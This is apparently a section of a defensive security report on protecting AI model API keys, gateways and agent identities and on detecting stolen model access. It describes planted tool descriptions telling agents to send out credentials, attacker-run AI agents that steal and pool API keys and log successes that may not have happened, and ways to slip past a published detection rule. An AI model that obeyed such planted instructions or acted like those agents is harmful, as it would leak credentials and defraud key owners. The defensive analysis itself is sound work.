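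A security chip can make copying the key much harder by signing data without revealing the key. OpenAI's Java library, for example, can use a key held in hardware. Hardware keys are useful for AI agents because an agent's software can run as many identical copies. Otsuka and colleagues argue that a service can't enforce an agent's uniqueness without tying it to hardware. If someone copies the agent's files to another machine, the copy won't have the original machine's key.

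But an intruder who controls the support product doesn't need to extract its key. They can send prompts through its existing connection or ask the chip to sign a new one. With DPoP, they can also have the client sign proofs dated in the future and copy them, along with the token, to another machine.

The person preparing the proofs may be an authorised user. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a work computer and uses them elsewhere to avoid the bank's audit controls. Similarly, an employee at a partner with access to a restricted model could make proofs for an unapproved colleague. Each proof contains a hash of the token, so it stops working when the token expires. A service can shorten this period by requiring each proof to include a recent nonce that the employee can't predict.

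Attestation may not detect an intruder either. A launch measurement is taken when the software starts, so exploiting a flaw in the running program doesn't change it. If the intruder replaces the program and restarts the machine, the next measurement should be different. But if the build the company approved already contained a malicious package, the company will have calculated the expected measurement from the infected software, and the two values will match.

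Unaltered software can also cause harm, as with the malware request in the first section or when the chatbot reads a document containing hidden instructions. Sharma calls this problem "trusted identity, untrusted action" and proposes restricting an agent's output to permitted types of action, but acknowledges that a permitted action can still be harmful and that the system would record it as compliant. The support company should therefore limit the product to the models it needs and cap its spending, because these limits apply even to requests that pass every test of origin.

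## Requests that arrive through gateways, contractors and agents

The checks described so far test whichever machine or program connects to the provider. In many companies that is a gateway, a server that receives inference requests from many callers and forwards them under its own credentials. A gateway gives the company one bill and lets it switch between models without rewriting its software.

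Suppose the support company routes every request from its production cluster, build system, developer and contractor through a gateway at 203.0.113.20. The gateway has a stable address, so the provider can now allow a single address and require a single certificate, even though the build system and the laptop have no stable address of their own. But both the address and the certificate belong to the gateway, so the provider can't tell the four callers apart, and the gateway has to check who is calling. If it accepts the same password from everyone, a thief who finds the password can send a request from a hotel room, and the provider will receive it from an approved address with a valid key.

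The shared identity also makes abuse harder to stop. If someone uses the gateway to write malware, the provider can disable the gateway's key, but the production cluster then loses access too. OpenAI and Anthropic let the sender label a request with an identifier for the end user, which helps the provider link requests from the same person. The gateway writes this label, so the provider has to trust the gateway to identify users correctly.

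### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the computer's billing records. Users could ask the compiler to save debugging information in a file of their choice, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it. A confused deputy is a trusted intermediary that someone induces to use its authority to do something they have no right to do themselves.

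The same mistake can happen at a gateway. Suppose the developer of a restricted model has approved the support company's security team to use it. The gateway holds two keys, one for ordinary models and one for the restricted model. The contractor has a gateway login for tuning prompts on an ordinary model.

1. The contractor sends a prompt and enters the restricted model's name in the request.
2. The gateway checks the contractor's login, which is valid.
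3. The gateway looks up the model's name, finds the restricted key and attaches it.
4. The provider checks the key, the address and the gateway's certificate. All three are correct.
5. The restricted model answers, and the gateway passes the answer to the contractor.

The gateway checked whether the contractor could use the gateway but not whether it could use this model, so the request succeeded without a stolen key or forged address. The simplest fix is to check the contractor's access to the model before step 3. Hardy preferred a design in which the caller must name what it wants and supply the authority to use it. Here, the contractor would have to send a credential for the restricted model, which it would not have.

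Server-side request forgery, described earlier, is another case of the confused deputy, in which an attacker gets a web server to send requests from its own position on the network. AI agents are especially easy to confuse because they take instructions from text, some of which comes from strangers. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) describes an attempt Amazon observed in August, in which an intruder tried to upload false tool descriptions to a server offering tools to agents. The descriptions contained instructions for agents to send their credentials to an outside machine. The upload failed, and Amazon found no agent that had used the descriptions. An agent that followed them would still have had a genuine workload identity.

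### Gateways as stores of keys

A gateway that serves many models may hold a key for each provider. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that recent research found gateways such as the widely used open-source program LiteLLM to be attractive targets because they combine credentials, model access and cloud permissions. In one attack Microsoft (2026) analysed, code running on a compromised LiteLLM gateway searched for keys, tokens and passwords and sent what it found to the attackers.

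In November 2026, Amazon reported that attackers had automated this kind of theft. They used Artex, an open-source program that directs AI agents to test systems for weaknesses. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted their API keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to make the model requests they needed to find more keys. The operators told the agents to prefer companies' production sites to personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by what it gave access to.

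Amazon learned this from the agents' requests. An agent usually sends the model a record of what it has done so the model can choose the next step. Between 3 October and 5 November, decoys set up by AWS captured requests that included the agents' operating memory. Those dates cover only the captures, although Cybernews gives them as the dates of the campaign. The FBI traces attackers' use of Artex back to at least August, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

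The records name hundreds of targets, including LiteLLM and One API gateways. Amazon cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them, and Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* adds that Amazon couldn't independently verify every outcome in the records. Because the agents wrote the records themselves, some of the successes in them may never have happened. The list is good evidence of what the attackers were looking for, but it doesn't show how many keys they stole.

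The operators required all outgoing traffic to pass through proxies, so an address rule at the provider would have blocked the agents' tests of stolen keys. The rule would not have stopped an attacker who took over the gateway itself. Columbus Post lists default administrator passwords and incomplete installations among the ways attackers can do this.

The same article describes a related case that Cloudflare investigated. Attackers obtained an account-wide token linked to a compromised build system, and the token worked from any address and had no rate limit. The attackers made about 400 requests for database copies in an hour, but Cloudflare did not confirm whether any succeeded. Restricting the token to the build system's address would have been a reasonable precaution, if the system had an address of its own.

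Owners have little time to fix a mistake. In the Amazon study that Infobae reports, the median time between switching on a new decoy and the first attempted exploit aimed at AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest attempt came after 87 seconds. In another case, an intruder that Amazon judged with moderate confidence to be an autonomous agent found cloud credentials on a decoy and tried them in less than ten seconds.

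A company that uses someone else's gateway also has to trust the gateway's operator with the content of its prompts. To test for leaks, HD Moore of Dragos, a security company, put fake passwords, keys and secret web addresses into nearly two million prompts between July and November 2026. Each secret went to one provider in one request, so any later use showed which route had leaked it, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Moore found signs of compromise at three or more hosting providers, and thieves tried some of the planted Amazon keys within hours. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that some resellers could also read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. The test does not show that every provider leaks, as Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes. Still, the support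 company has a reason to keep keys out of its prompts, since a thief could take one without entering the company's network.

### The reported access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted the companies, which included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, to be able to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

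On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme, and had used it regularly since. Its sources were documents and one person who asked not to be named. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that this person had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work, and that the group inferred where to find Mythos partly from information exposed in an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works with AI developers.

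In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had not detected any breach beyond that environment or any compromise of its own systems. Anthropic did not say who had used the model, for how long or with whose credentials.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the weak point was access to Mythos held by people who worked for neither Anthropic nor its announced partners. Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models, and their staff may need access to a model before any customer does.

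Allowing requests from a vendor's network can admit people the developer never approved. Suppose the vendor has 200 employees, of whom five are supposed to evaluate the restricted model. The allowlist also admits the other 195, along with anyone to whom an employee gives remote access. Testing the vendor's machines wouldn't exclude them either, because a colleague can use an approved machine. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* concludes that the episode shows the risk of restricting a model through vendors' environments rather than technical controls. But an address rule for a vendor's network is itself a technical control, so the more useful distinction is between controls that identify a person and those that identify only where the person works.

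A developer could require each of the five evaluators to sign in with a hardware security key, and give each one access only to specific models. Permission to evaluate last year's model would then not extend to this year's. An evaluator could still enter prompts for friends, but the developer could tell from its records which evaluator had signed in, which it couldn't do if everyone at the vendor shared a credential.

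Filtering prompts would probably not have revealed the group. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that the group's members reportedly avoided security questions and asked for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attention. The same article traces the breach at Mercor to a compromise of LiteLLM, which is gateway software. A weakness in LiteLLM may therefore have helped the group find a model that was not served through it.

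### Carrying the original caller's identity forward

The support company can give each caller a separate credential with the provider and have the gateway forward each request under the sender's credential. The provider can then disable the contractor's credential without affecting production. This needs no new technology, but someone who breaks into the gateway can steal every credential stored there, and the contractor can still lend theirs to a colleague.

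Token exchange lets the company name both a person and the software acting for that person. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020) define it in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard numbered RFC 8693. Suppose the developer, whose login is "dana", asks a coding agent to fix a fault, and the agent needs to call a model:

1. Dana logs in and receives a token that names her.
2. The agent receives its own token from the platform that runs it.
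3. The agent sends both tokens to the company's authorization server.
4. The server checks the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can contain a claim called "may_act" that names an agent she permits.
5. The server returns a new token that names them both.

The new token might contain these claims, along with an expiry time:

```json
{
  "iss": "support-co-login",
  "aud": "support-co-gateway",
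  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "inference",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

The token's subject is the person for whom the work is done, and "act" identifies the current actor, which is the agent sending the request. The gateway can refuse the request if either Dana or the agent is not allowed to use the model. If the contractor in the earlier example had used such a token, the gateway would have had the name it needed to refuse the restricted model.

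The standard calls this delegation, and contrasts it with impersonation, in which the new token names only Dana. Impersonation is easier to add to an old system, because the system needs no changes to treat the agent as Dana. But if the agent deletes the wrong files, the log will record Dana as the user who deleted them.

An agent may also pass part of its task to a second agent. The authorization server can then preserve the chain by putting the second agent in "act" and nesting the first inside it. Under the standard, a service must base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A company that wanted to refuse every request passed through the contractor's agent would therefore have to apply that rule when the authorization server issues the token.

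The two names may not reach the model provider. OpenAI's and Anthropic's federated tokens act as a service account, so the token exchange would normally remove Dana's name. For now, a token naming both is most useful at the company's own gateway and in its logs. Unless the server binds that token to a private key, it is a bearer credential, and a compromised gateway could reuse it until it expires.

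A signed request gives stronger evidence about the content. Under HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, Dana's software can sign selected parts of a request, including a hash of the body, which DPoP leaves unsigned. If the gateway changes the prompt after Dana's software has signed it, the hash no longer matches. But many gateways change requests for good reasons, such as translating one provider's format into another's, adding standing instructions or removing customers' names, and each of these changes breaks the signature. A gateway can instead check Dana's signature, keep the signed original as a record and sign the altered version itself. The provider then has to trust the gateway again, but an investigator can later compare the two versions.

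| What reaches the service | What the service learns about the caller | What an intruder in the gateway can do |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's key | Nothing beyond the gateway | Send any request as the gateway |
| The gateway's key and a user label | The name that the gateway wrote | Write any name |
| A separate credential for each user | Whose credential the gateway used | Use every credential that it stores or receives |
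| A token naming the user and the agent | Both names, if it trusts the server that signed them | Reuse the token until it expires, unless it is bound to a key |
| A request signed by the user's software | Whose key signed this content | Block the request or resend it, but not alter the signed parts |

### Is workload identity enough for agents?

Supporters of workload identity for agents argue that an agent is a program like any other, so a company can identify the agents in its own cluster with its existing tools and disable any that misbehave. Workload identity is a clear improvement on shared API keys.

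Critics object that workload identity assumes a company controls the infrastructure where its workloads run. SPIRE, for example, needs its own software on every machine. The support company can install this software in its production cluster. It can't install it on the contractor's computers or inside a coding product whose agents run on the vendor's servers. Another company's agent may also reach the gateway from a platform the support company has never heard of.

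The usual answer is federation, in which the support company accepts tokens signed by the vendor's platform. The company then has to rely on the vendor to check its agents properly. If the vendor gives all its agents the same identity, a company that accepts that identity admits agents working for any of the vendor's customers. Workload identity can therefore still work despite the objection, but it is only as reliable as the platform that issues it.

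Even when the company controls everything, an agent's workload identity doesn't show whom the agent is working for. One agent may work for Dana at ten o'clock and for the contractor a minute later, but its identity doesn't change because it is the same process in the same container. A service that checks only that identity will give both people the agent's full access. A token that names both the agent and the person it is working for deals with this case, as long as the agent uses the right person's token for each task. An agent that holds both people's tokens in memory could mix them up, or follow hidden instructions to use the wrong one. Running a separate copy of the agent for each person would be safer.

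Okta advises companies to assign a human owner to every agent and to require narrowly defined permissions for the resources agents can reach. It favours the cross app access protocol, which it says is less vulnerable than a central gateway because authorisation is distributed. Okta sells identity software, so it benefits if companies follow this advice, but gateway thefts like those in Amazon's report support its point about centralisation. If every agent has a named owner, the company knows whom to call when one goes wrong, but not whom the agent was working for at the time.

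How much identity information a request needs depends on the job. No person is waiting for the result of the support company's nightly test, so the name of the build job is enough. The coding agent acts for different people with different rights, so the gateway also needs to know which person each request is for. The company may have to keep using static keys for agents it can't move to a platform it trusts. Okta recommends storing such keys in a protected vault and restricting them with IP allowlists, so the old location check is still useful for these agents.

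### One caller behind many accounts

A gateway makes many callers look like one. A proxy network can do the reverse by relaying one caller's requests through many machines, often in different countries, so that they reach the provider from unrelated addresses. If each address also uses its own account, the requests look like ordinary traffic from thousands of small customers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It said they had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies had reason to hide their identities as well as how much they were collecting. In one case, a proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts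 at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic attributed the activity to the companies using its own records of IP addresses and request details, which other companies corroborated in some cases, so outsiders can't easily check the attribution.

This did not require stealing a key. Each account could have its own valid key, used by the people who had opened the account, and mutual TLS or a bound token would only have confirmed that the same holder was still using it. An allowlist set by the account's owner would not have helped either, because the owner was the one hiding. None of these checks establishes which person or organisation is behind a request, and that was the information being falsified.

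Blocking addresses is a weak response here too, and blocking a shared proxy address may also cut off an honest customer. Limits on each account don't help much either, because sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, and a cap of 1,000 per account would not have affected the average account. The provider can make new accounts harder to obtain by checking identity documents or company registrations, but a reseller with genuine documents could still pass the access on. To apply a limit to the whole operation, the provider first has to identify which accounts belong to it.

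## Detecting traffic from unexpected sources

A provider has to compare many requests over time to find a group of accounts that one operator controls. The same kind of comparison can expose a stolen key that no allowlist covers. The key on the developer's laptop, for example, has no allowlist because the laptop may connect from home on Monday and from a hotel on Tuesday. The support company can flag unusual requests made with such a key, which means answering them and alerting someone, instead of blocking them before the model runs.

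A service has to decide whether to block a request in a fraction of a second, using what it knows at that moment. It can flag a request hours later, after comparing it with others, so it can use signs that mean little on their own, but someone using a stolen key gets answers in the meantime. The company can also combine blocking and flagging. If an allowlist blocks a request that carried the valid production key, the thief gets no answer, and the key's owner can infer that someone else probably has the key.

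### What a detector needs to record

For the production key, a detector could use these fields:

| Field | Normal value | Possible sign of theft | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The production key, in use every day | An old key comes back into use after months | An engineer may have restarted an old program |
| Workload | The support product | Another program uses the product's service account | An intruder inside the product has its identity |
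| Source address and network operator | 203.0.113.10, at the company's cloud provider | A home connection or an unknown hosting firm | A thief can use a proxy |
| Client software | One version of a Python library | A program in another language | The caller writes this field |
| Model | One mid-priced model | The most expensive model, or one call to each of twenty | A thief can choose the usual model |
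| Volume | About 2,000 requests an hour | A jump in requests, tokens or spending | Heavy normal use can hide it |
| Time | Busiest in office hours | Steady traffic all night | The company may have new customers abroad |
| Refusals | Almost none | Errors for missing permissions, invalid requests or rate limits | Faulty software causes them too |

The network operator is the organisation that runs the block of IP addresses a request came from. It is often more useful to check than the address itself, because a developer's home IP address may change every week while the broadband company stays the same. Commercial databases also label addresses as home, hosting or VPN connections, though not always correctly. A home connection is normal for a key used on a developer's laptop but very odd for a production key.

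The client software's name is the easiest field to forge. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who searched decoy web servers for AI credentials in August and September. In each run, the thief's script used between 43 and 473 false names, many of them the names of AI companies' web crawlers, to make one scan look like many visitors. A familiar client name is therefore poor evidence that a request is genuine, but an unfamiliar one is still worth checking because a thief may not know which software the credentials' owner uses.

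Refusals are useful because thieves often test what a key can do by making calls that fail, like the deliberately invalid requests in Sysdig's first case. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* includes a detection rule for model calls that return error codes typical of such tests. The company should also record requests that don't call a model at all. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* describes attackers who check whether an account is recording prompts and try to switch the recording off if it is. The support product has no reason to make such requests, so even one from its credential should trigger an alert.

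The same article warns that attackers spread their calls across a cloud provider's regions. An alert with a separate threshold for each region may never trigger, even as the total bill rises, so the detector has to add up calls across all regions.

### Building a baseline for each credential

A baseline is a record of how a credential normally behaves. The support company could build one for the production key in five steps:

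1. It chooses a period, such as the last 30 days, in which it has found no sign of theft.
2. It lists the network operators, client programs and models that appear with the key.
3. It works out the usual number of requests, tokens and refusals for each hour of the week.
4. It compares each new request with the lists, and each new hour with the usual numbers.
5. It adds a new operator, program or model to the lists only after someone has confirmed that it is legitimate.

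A single baseline for the whole company would not work well because it would include the developer's home connection. A thief who used the production key from another customer's connection at the same broadband provider would then look normal. An access token that expires after ten minutes has no history, so the company should attach the baseline to the service account behind the token. If all requests pass through a gateway, only the gateway can keep separate baselines.

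For volume, one simple score is

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / (1.4826 × *d*),

where *x* is the number of requests in the current hour, *m* is the median for comparable hours, and *d* is the median distance of those hours from *m*. Medians are useful here because one freak hour in the past barely changes them. The factor 1.4826 makes the divisor equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. A company might investigate any hour with a score above 3 or 4.

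Suppose a thief adds 26,700 requests an hour to the normal traffic of either of two invented accounts:

| Account | Median, *m* | Typical distance, *d* | Score with the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support product | 2,000 | 300 | 60 |
| Research group running large experiments | 50,000 | 30,000 | 0.6 |

The theft is obvious in one account but invisible in the other. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a real case like the obvious one. A small Mexican company normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, but in February someone used its compromised API key to run up more than $82,000 in about two days. Almost any spending alert would have caught this early.

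Many account owners don't have spending alerts. Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked secrets, examined AWS keys that had leaked since 2022. According to CNews' *10000 украденных и распубликованных ключей к «облаку» Amazon работают* (2026), the company found spending alerts in only 262 (just under 10 percent) of the 2,754 accounts whose settings it could read. All these accounts had leaked a key, so their owners may be less careful than most.

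### A published rule for long-term keys

A detector can also use a fixed rule that needs no baseline. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, publishes one for Bedrock. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* works on AWS's activity log and raises an alert when two things happen in order:

1. Someone successfully asks Bedrock for its list of models, using a key whose identifier begins with "AKIA". AWS gives this prefix to long-term keys.
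2. Within 15 minutes, someone successfully calls a model with the same key.

Programs in production usually use short-lived credentials, and their engineers have already chosen a model. A thief who has just obtained a long-term key may first need to look at the list of models.

The rule runs every ten minutes and searches the last 30 minutes of records. Suppose a thief lists the models at 12:01 and calls one at 12:14. The run at 12:10 finds only the first event. The run at 12:20 searches back to 11:50, finds both, and raises an alert with a risk score of 73. Analysts use the score to decide which alerts to read first. It doesn't mean that theft is 73 percent likely. The searches overlap so that a run falling between two events doesn't cause the rule to miss the pair, provided the log records arrive within about five minutes.

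The rule doesn't use the source address. The analyst checks it after an alert, along with who owns the key, whether the owner may use Bedrock, whether the key appears in any public code, and whether the call started a burst. If the support company's developer has been trying out models with a long-term key, the alert is a false positive, and Elastic lists this as a known cause. The analyst would see that the call came from the developer's usual address and software, and close the case. Elastic advises moving such developers to short-lived credentials, which would also make the rule more useful by reducing false alerts.

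A thief can avoid the rule by waiting 16 minutes, or by guessing the name of a model instead of asking for the list. The rule also requires both events to succeed, so it misses test calls designed to fail. It doesn't cover the newer Bedrock interface for requests in OpenAI's format. In the case CrowdStrike reported, the attacker exchanged a long-term key for temporary credentials before calling models at scale. If that happened on AWS, the temporary credentials would have had a different prefix, so the later calls would not have matched. Even with a match, the rule might have caught the first burst too late, since the burst lasted two minutes and the rule runs every ten minutes.

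Elastic gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the rule, and Wiz and the Cloud Security Alliance give none for the signals they recommend. There appears to be no public test of how reliably any detector finds stolen model access.

### Two thefts traced from the first test call

In October 2026, attackers broke into several platforms where developers build and host AI applications. They were mainly after environment variables, the settings where customers store passwords and keys. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine platforms that had disclosed incidents by 30 October, and the list later grew to 15. Both work for Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. They traced two companies' keys, stolen in one of these break-ins, to large-scale theft on Bedrock.

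Before the theft, both keys had carried heavy traffic from the platform's own servers. Within 30 minutes of the attackers gaining access to the keys, someone on a home internet connection tested each key once, in a sweep that covered keys from several organisations in one minute. In each test, a request to Claude Fable 5.1 failed, and a second request, to Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded.

For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 unauthorised calls a day. The calls came from one small program written in Go, which used one key and then the other about a minute later. Read and McCarthy conclude that a single job was checking whether the keys still worked.

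On the fourth day, the thieves began to prepare the key that Read and McCarthy call Case A for heavy use. They sent one call to each of many models through a changing set of proxies with dozens of addresses. Every model except Fable responded. A few hours later, a script on a home connection checked how much capacity the account could use, and 22 seconds later the bulk traffic began from the same address. The thieves made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and about 90 percent succeeded. The theft ended when the owner dealt with the key.

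The other key had tighter restrictions. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the key appeared seven days after the break-in, in what seemed to be a reseller's pool. One address then made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Wiz estimates that the two thefts together cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

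| Stage | What the thieves did | What the key's owner could have noticed | What only someone watching several customers could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | One test from a home connection | A new network operator and a refused model | One address testing several organisations' keys in a minute |
| Following days | 14 to 120 calls a day | A new client program | The same program using two companies' keys in step |
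| Day four, Case A | One call to each of many models | Unfamiliar models and dozens of new addresses | |
| Hours later, Case A | Questions about the account's capacity | Questions that a production program rarely asks | |
| Bulk use, Case A | 800,000 calls in 30 hours | Volume, spending and a new address | |
| Bulk use from day seven, other key | 1.7 million calls in 13 hours | Volume, spending, a new address and several hundred thousand failed calls | |

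A volume alert would not have worked until the bulk use started, because 120 extra calls a day go unnoticed on a busy key. The source of the first test was a much earlier signal. Both keys were normally used from the platform's servers, so a home connection was far outside their baseline. An owner who acted on it would have had about four days to replace one key and a week to replace the other, compared with 22 seconds for an owner who waited for the questions about capacity.

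If the detector had built its baseline automatically, adding every source and program to its lists after a few quiet days, it would have accepted the thieves' Go program before the bulk use began. A person should therefore confirm new entries.

The sweep was a stronger signal for Amazon than for either owner. One new address might belong to a travelling engineer, but few honest callers use several unrelated organisations' keys within a minute. Hosting platforms and gateways that serve many customers may do so, and the provider would have to recognise them before acting on the pattern.

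Read and McCarthy chose these two cases as examples, and they don't report whether either owner had a detector running. The delay between test and bulk use may also be shorter in other thefts. Permiso's decoy key went six weeks without heavy use, but the attacker in CrowdStrike's case began heavy use as soon as the account allowed it.

Thieves tend to test keys before using them heavily, so a company can plant one for them to find. A canary credential looks valid, but no legitimate program uses it, and any attempt to use it raises an alert. hrbrmstr placed AWS canaries on the decoy servers mentioned above, and the thief took 53 of them over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried to call Bedrock's cheapest model. In the last run, the call came from a machine that had never visited the decoys, so blocking the address used to steal the credential would not have blocked its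 use.

The support company could store a canary next to the real key on its hosting platform. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, the attackers who broke into Railway searched for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys. A canary with such a name would probably attract them. If it triggered an alert, the company would need to replace the real key too. The canary can't detect someone who steals only the real key, and an experienced thief may recognise it as a canary.

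### The METR theft and heavy legitimate use

In March, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, and METR took three weeks to stop the attacker from using it (METR, 2026). One of METR's researchers was running AI agents on a personal server, and a programming error had disabled its login page. The attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key and got it. The attacker then used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. METR didn't have to pay because the models' developer had given it the credits for free.

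This is an average of roughly $29,000 a day, which would stand out in most small organisations. METR gives three reasons why its staff didn't notice sooner. First, they were used to experiments that consume huge numbers of tokens, and to frequent strange errors, many of them spurious, when testing unreleased models. Second, their usage dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to everyone. Third, the credits were free, so spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time there was no way to set a limit on that kind of key.

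The first reason is that ordinary experiments would also have exceeded a threshold low enough to catch the theft, as the research group's row in the table of volume scores shows. A baseline for each researcher's key might have helped, since one person's agents normally use much less than the whole organisation, but METR doesn't say whether other people used the stolen key.

The source address might not have helped, because the attacker had also installed a login key on the researcher's server and could have sent the requests from there. METR doesn't report where they came from. In the Wiz cases, the source was an earlier signal than volume, but if a thief keeps using the original machine, the only signals may be the volume of requests, their timing and the models used.

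METR could also have compared its usage with its plans. It found the theft by realising that the increase wasn't part of any evaluation. If every large experiment had a name, a start time and a budget, a program could make this comparison each day and report any usage the experiments didn't account for. METR has since added spending alerts where keys allow them, set up monitoring for unusual key use, and tried to remove uninformative alerts.

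### Why most alerts can be false

Removing useless alerts matters because thefts are rare compared with legitimate changes of address. Suppose a large company counts a "source change" each time a credential is used from a network where its detector hasn't seen that credential before. The company has 60,000 source changes a month, mostly from build jobs and travelling staff, and one is a theft. If the detector flags 95 percent of malicious changes and 1 percent of legitimate ones, it will probably catch the theft, but it will also raise about 600 false alerts. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any detector.

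The detector will flag about 1 percent of the 59,999 honest changes, which is 600 false alerts. It will flag the theft with a probability of 0.95. The share of alerts that are real, called the precision, is

precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 600) ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16 percent.

In general, if a fraction *π* of changes are malicious, the detector catches a fraction *t* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then

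precision = *tπ* / (*tπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a month | Precision | Time to check them, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 600 | 0.16 percent | 100 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 60 | 1.6 percent | 10 hours |
| 0.01 percent | 6 | 14 percent | 1 hour |

If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest changes, an analyst would read more than 600 alerts for each real theft. After a few weeks, the analyst may start closing alerts without looking. Even if the detector caught every theft, the same false-alarm rate would mean that precision rose only from 0.16 to 0.17 percent.

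The company can reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign of theft. Suppose 1 percent of the honest changes the detector flags are followed by a refused request for a model the credential has never used. False alerts then fall from 600 to six. If 80 percent of detected thefts show the second sign, precision rises to about 11 percent, but the chance of catching a theft falls from 95 to 76 percent. Elastic's rule combines two events for a similar reason.

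The gain depends on how often the two signs occur together in honest use. A developer who tests a new model from a hotel, for example, would show both signs. If 20 percent of the falsely flagged changes showed the second sign, 120 false alerts would remain.

Treating credentials separately can help more. The production key has one address, which might legitimately change once a year when an engineer replaces the NAT device, and the engineer usually knows about that beforehand. Any other change is well worth an analyst's time. Build jobs cause most of the 60,000 changes, and federation already provides better evidence about them than their addresses do. If the company checks build jobs' identity tokens instead of flagging their address changes, the remaining alerts will mostly concern people and long-term keys.

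### Choosing a response

An alert can lead to anything from an email to the loss of a key. If *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *L* is the loss that a response would prevent, and *C* is the cost of responding to an honest request, the response is worthwhile on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. This happens when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose that stopping a theft immediately would save $50,000. Revoking the production key by mistake would stop the support product for an hour and cost $5,000, so the company should revoke that key automatically only if *p*, the probability of theft, is above about 9 percent. Revoking the laptop's key by mistake would waste half an hour of the developer's time, say $50, so the threshold for that key is about 0.1 percent.

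An alert with 14 percent precision passes both thresholds. One with 0.16 percent precision justifies revoking the laptop's key but not the production key. Even for laptops, 600 mistaken revocations a month would cost $30,000 and probably lead staff to look for ways around the detector. A gentler response would be better for most of these alerts.

| Response | Harm if the request was honest | What a thief can still do |
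|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | A few minutes of an analyst's time | Everything, until the analyst acts |
| Ask for extra verification | A short interruption for a person, or a failed job | Continue, if the thief can pass the new check |
| Throttle | Slow or missing answers at busy times | Continue at the lower rate |
| Deny selected models | Features that use those models stop | Use other models |
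| Revoke the credential | Everything that depends on it stops | Use other credentials obtained earlier |

Extra verification suits the laptop, because the developer can confirm a new location with a hardware security key in a few seconds, and a thief who has only copied a session token can't. No one is present to confirm a build job, but the service could ask it for a fresh identity token from its platform. This would stop a thief who copied an old token, but not a malicious package running inside the job.

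Throttling limits the damage while an analyst investigates. With a limit of 5,000 calls an hour, the thieves in Case A could have made at most 150,000 calls in their 30 hours, 81 percent fewer than they did. They used a Bedrock feature that routes calls to any region with spare capacity, and only about 6 percent of their calls hit Amazon's ordinary limits. Throttling can also start too late, as it did in the CrowdStrike case.

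A limit on the whole key can hurt its owner, because the thief's requests may use up the allowance and leave the support product unable to get answers. A lower limit for new sources only would avoid this. The production cluster would keep its full allowance, while an unfamiliar home connection would get perhaps 50 calls a day until someone approved it. The company would need a gateway or provider that can set limits by source.

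Blocking access to some models is a narrower response than disabling the key. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* gives an example policy that denies inference on a chosen model. In Case A, Opus models accounted for three quarters of the successful calls. If the support product never uses Opus, the company can block those models without affecting the product. But the thieves knew from their tests that many other models would work, so permitting only the product's own model is safer.

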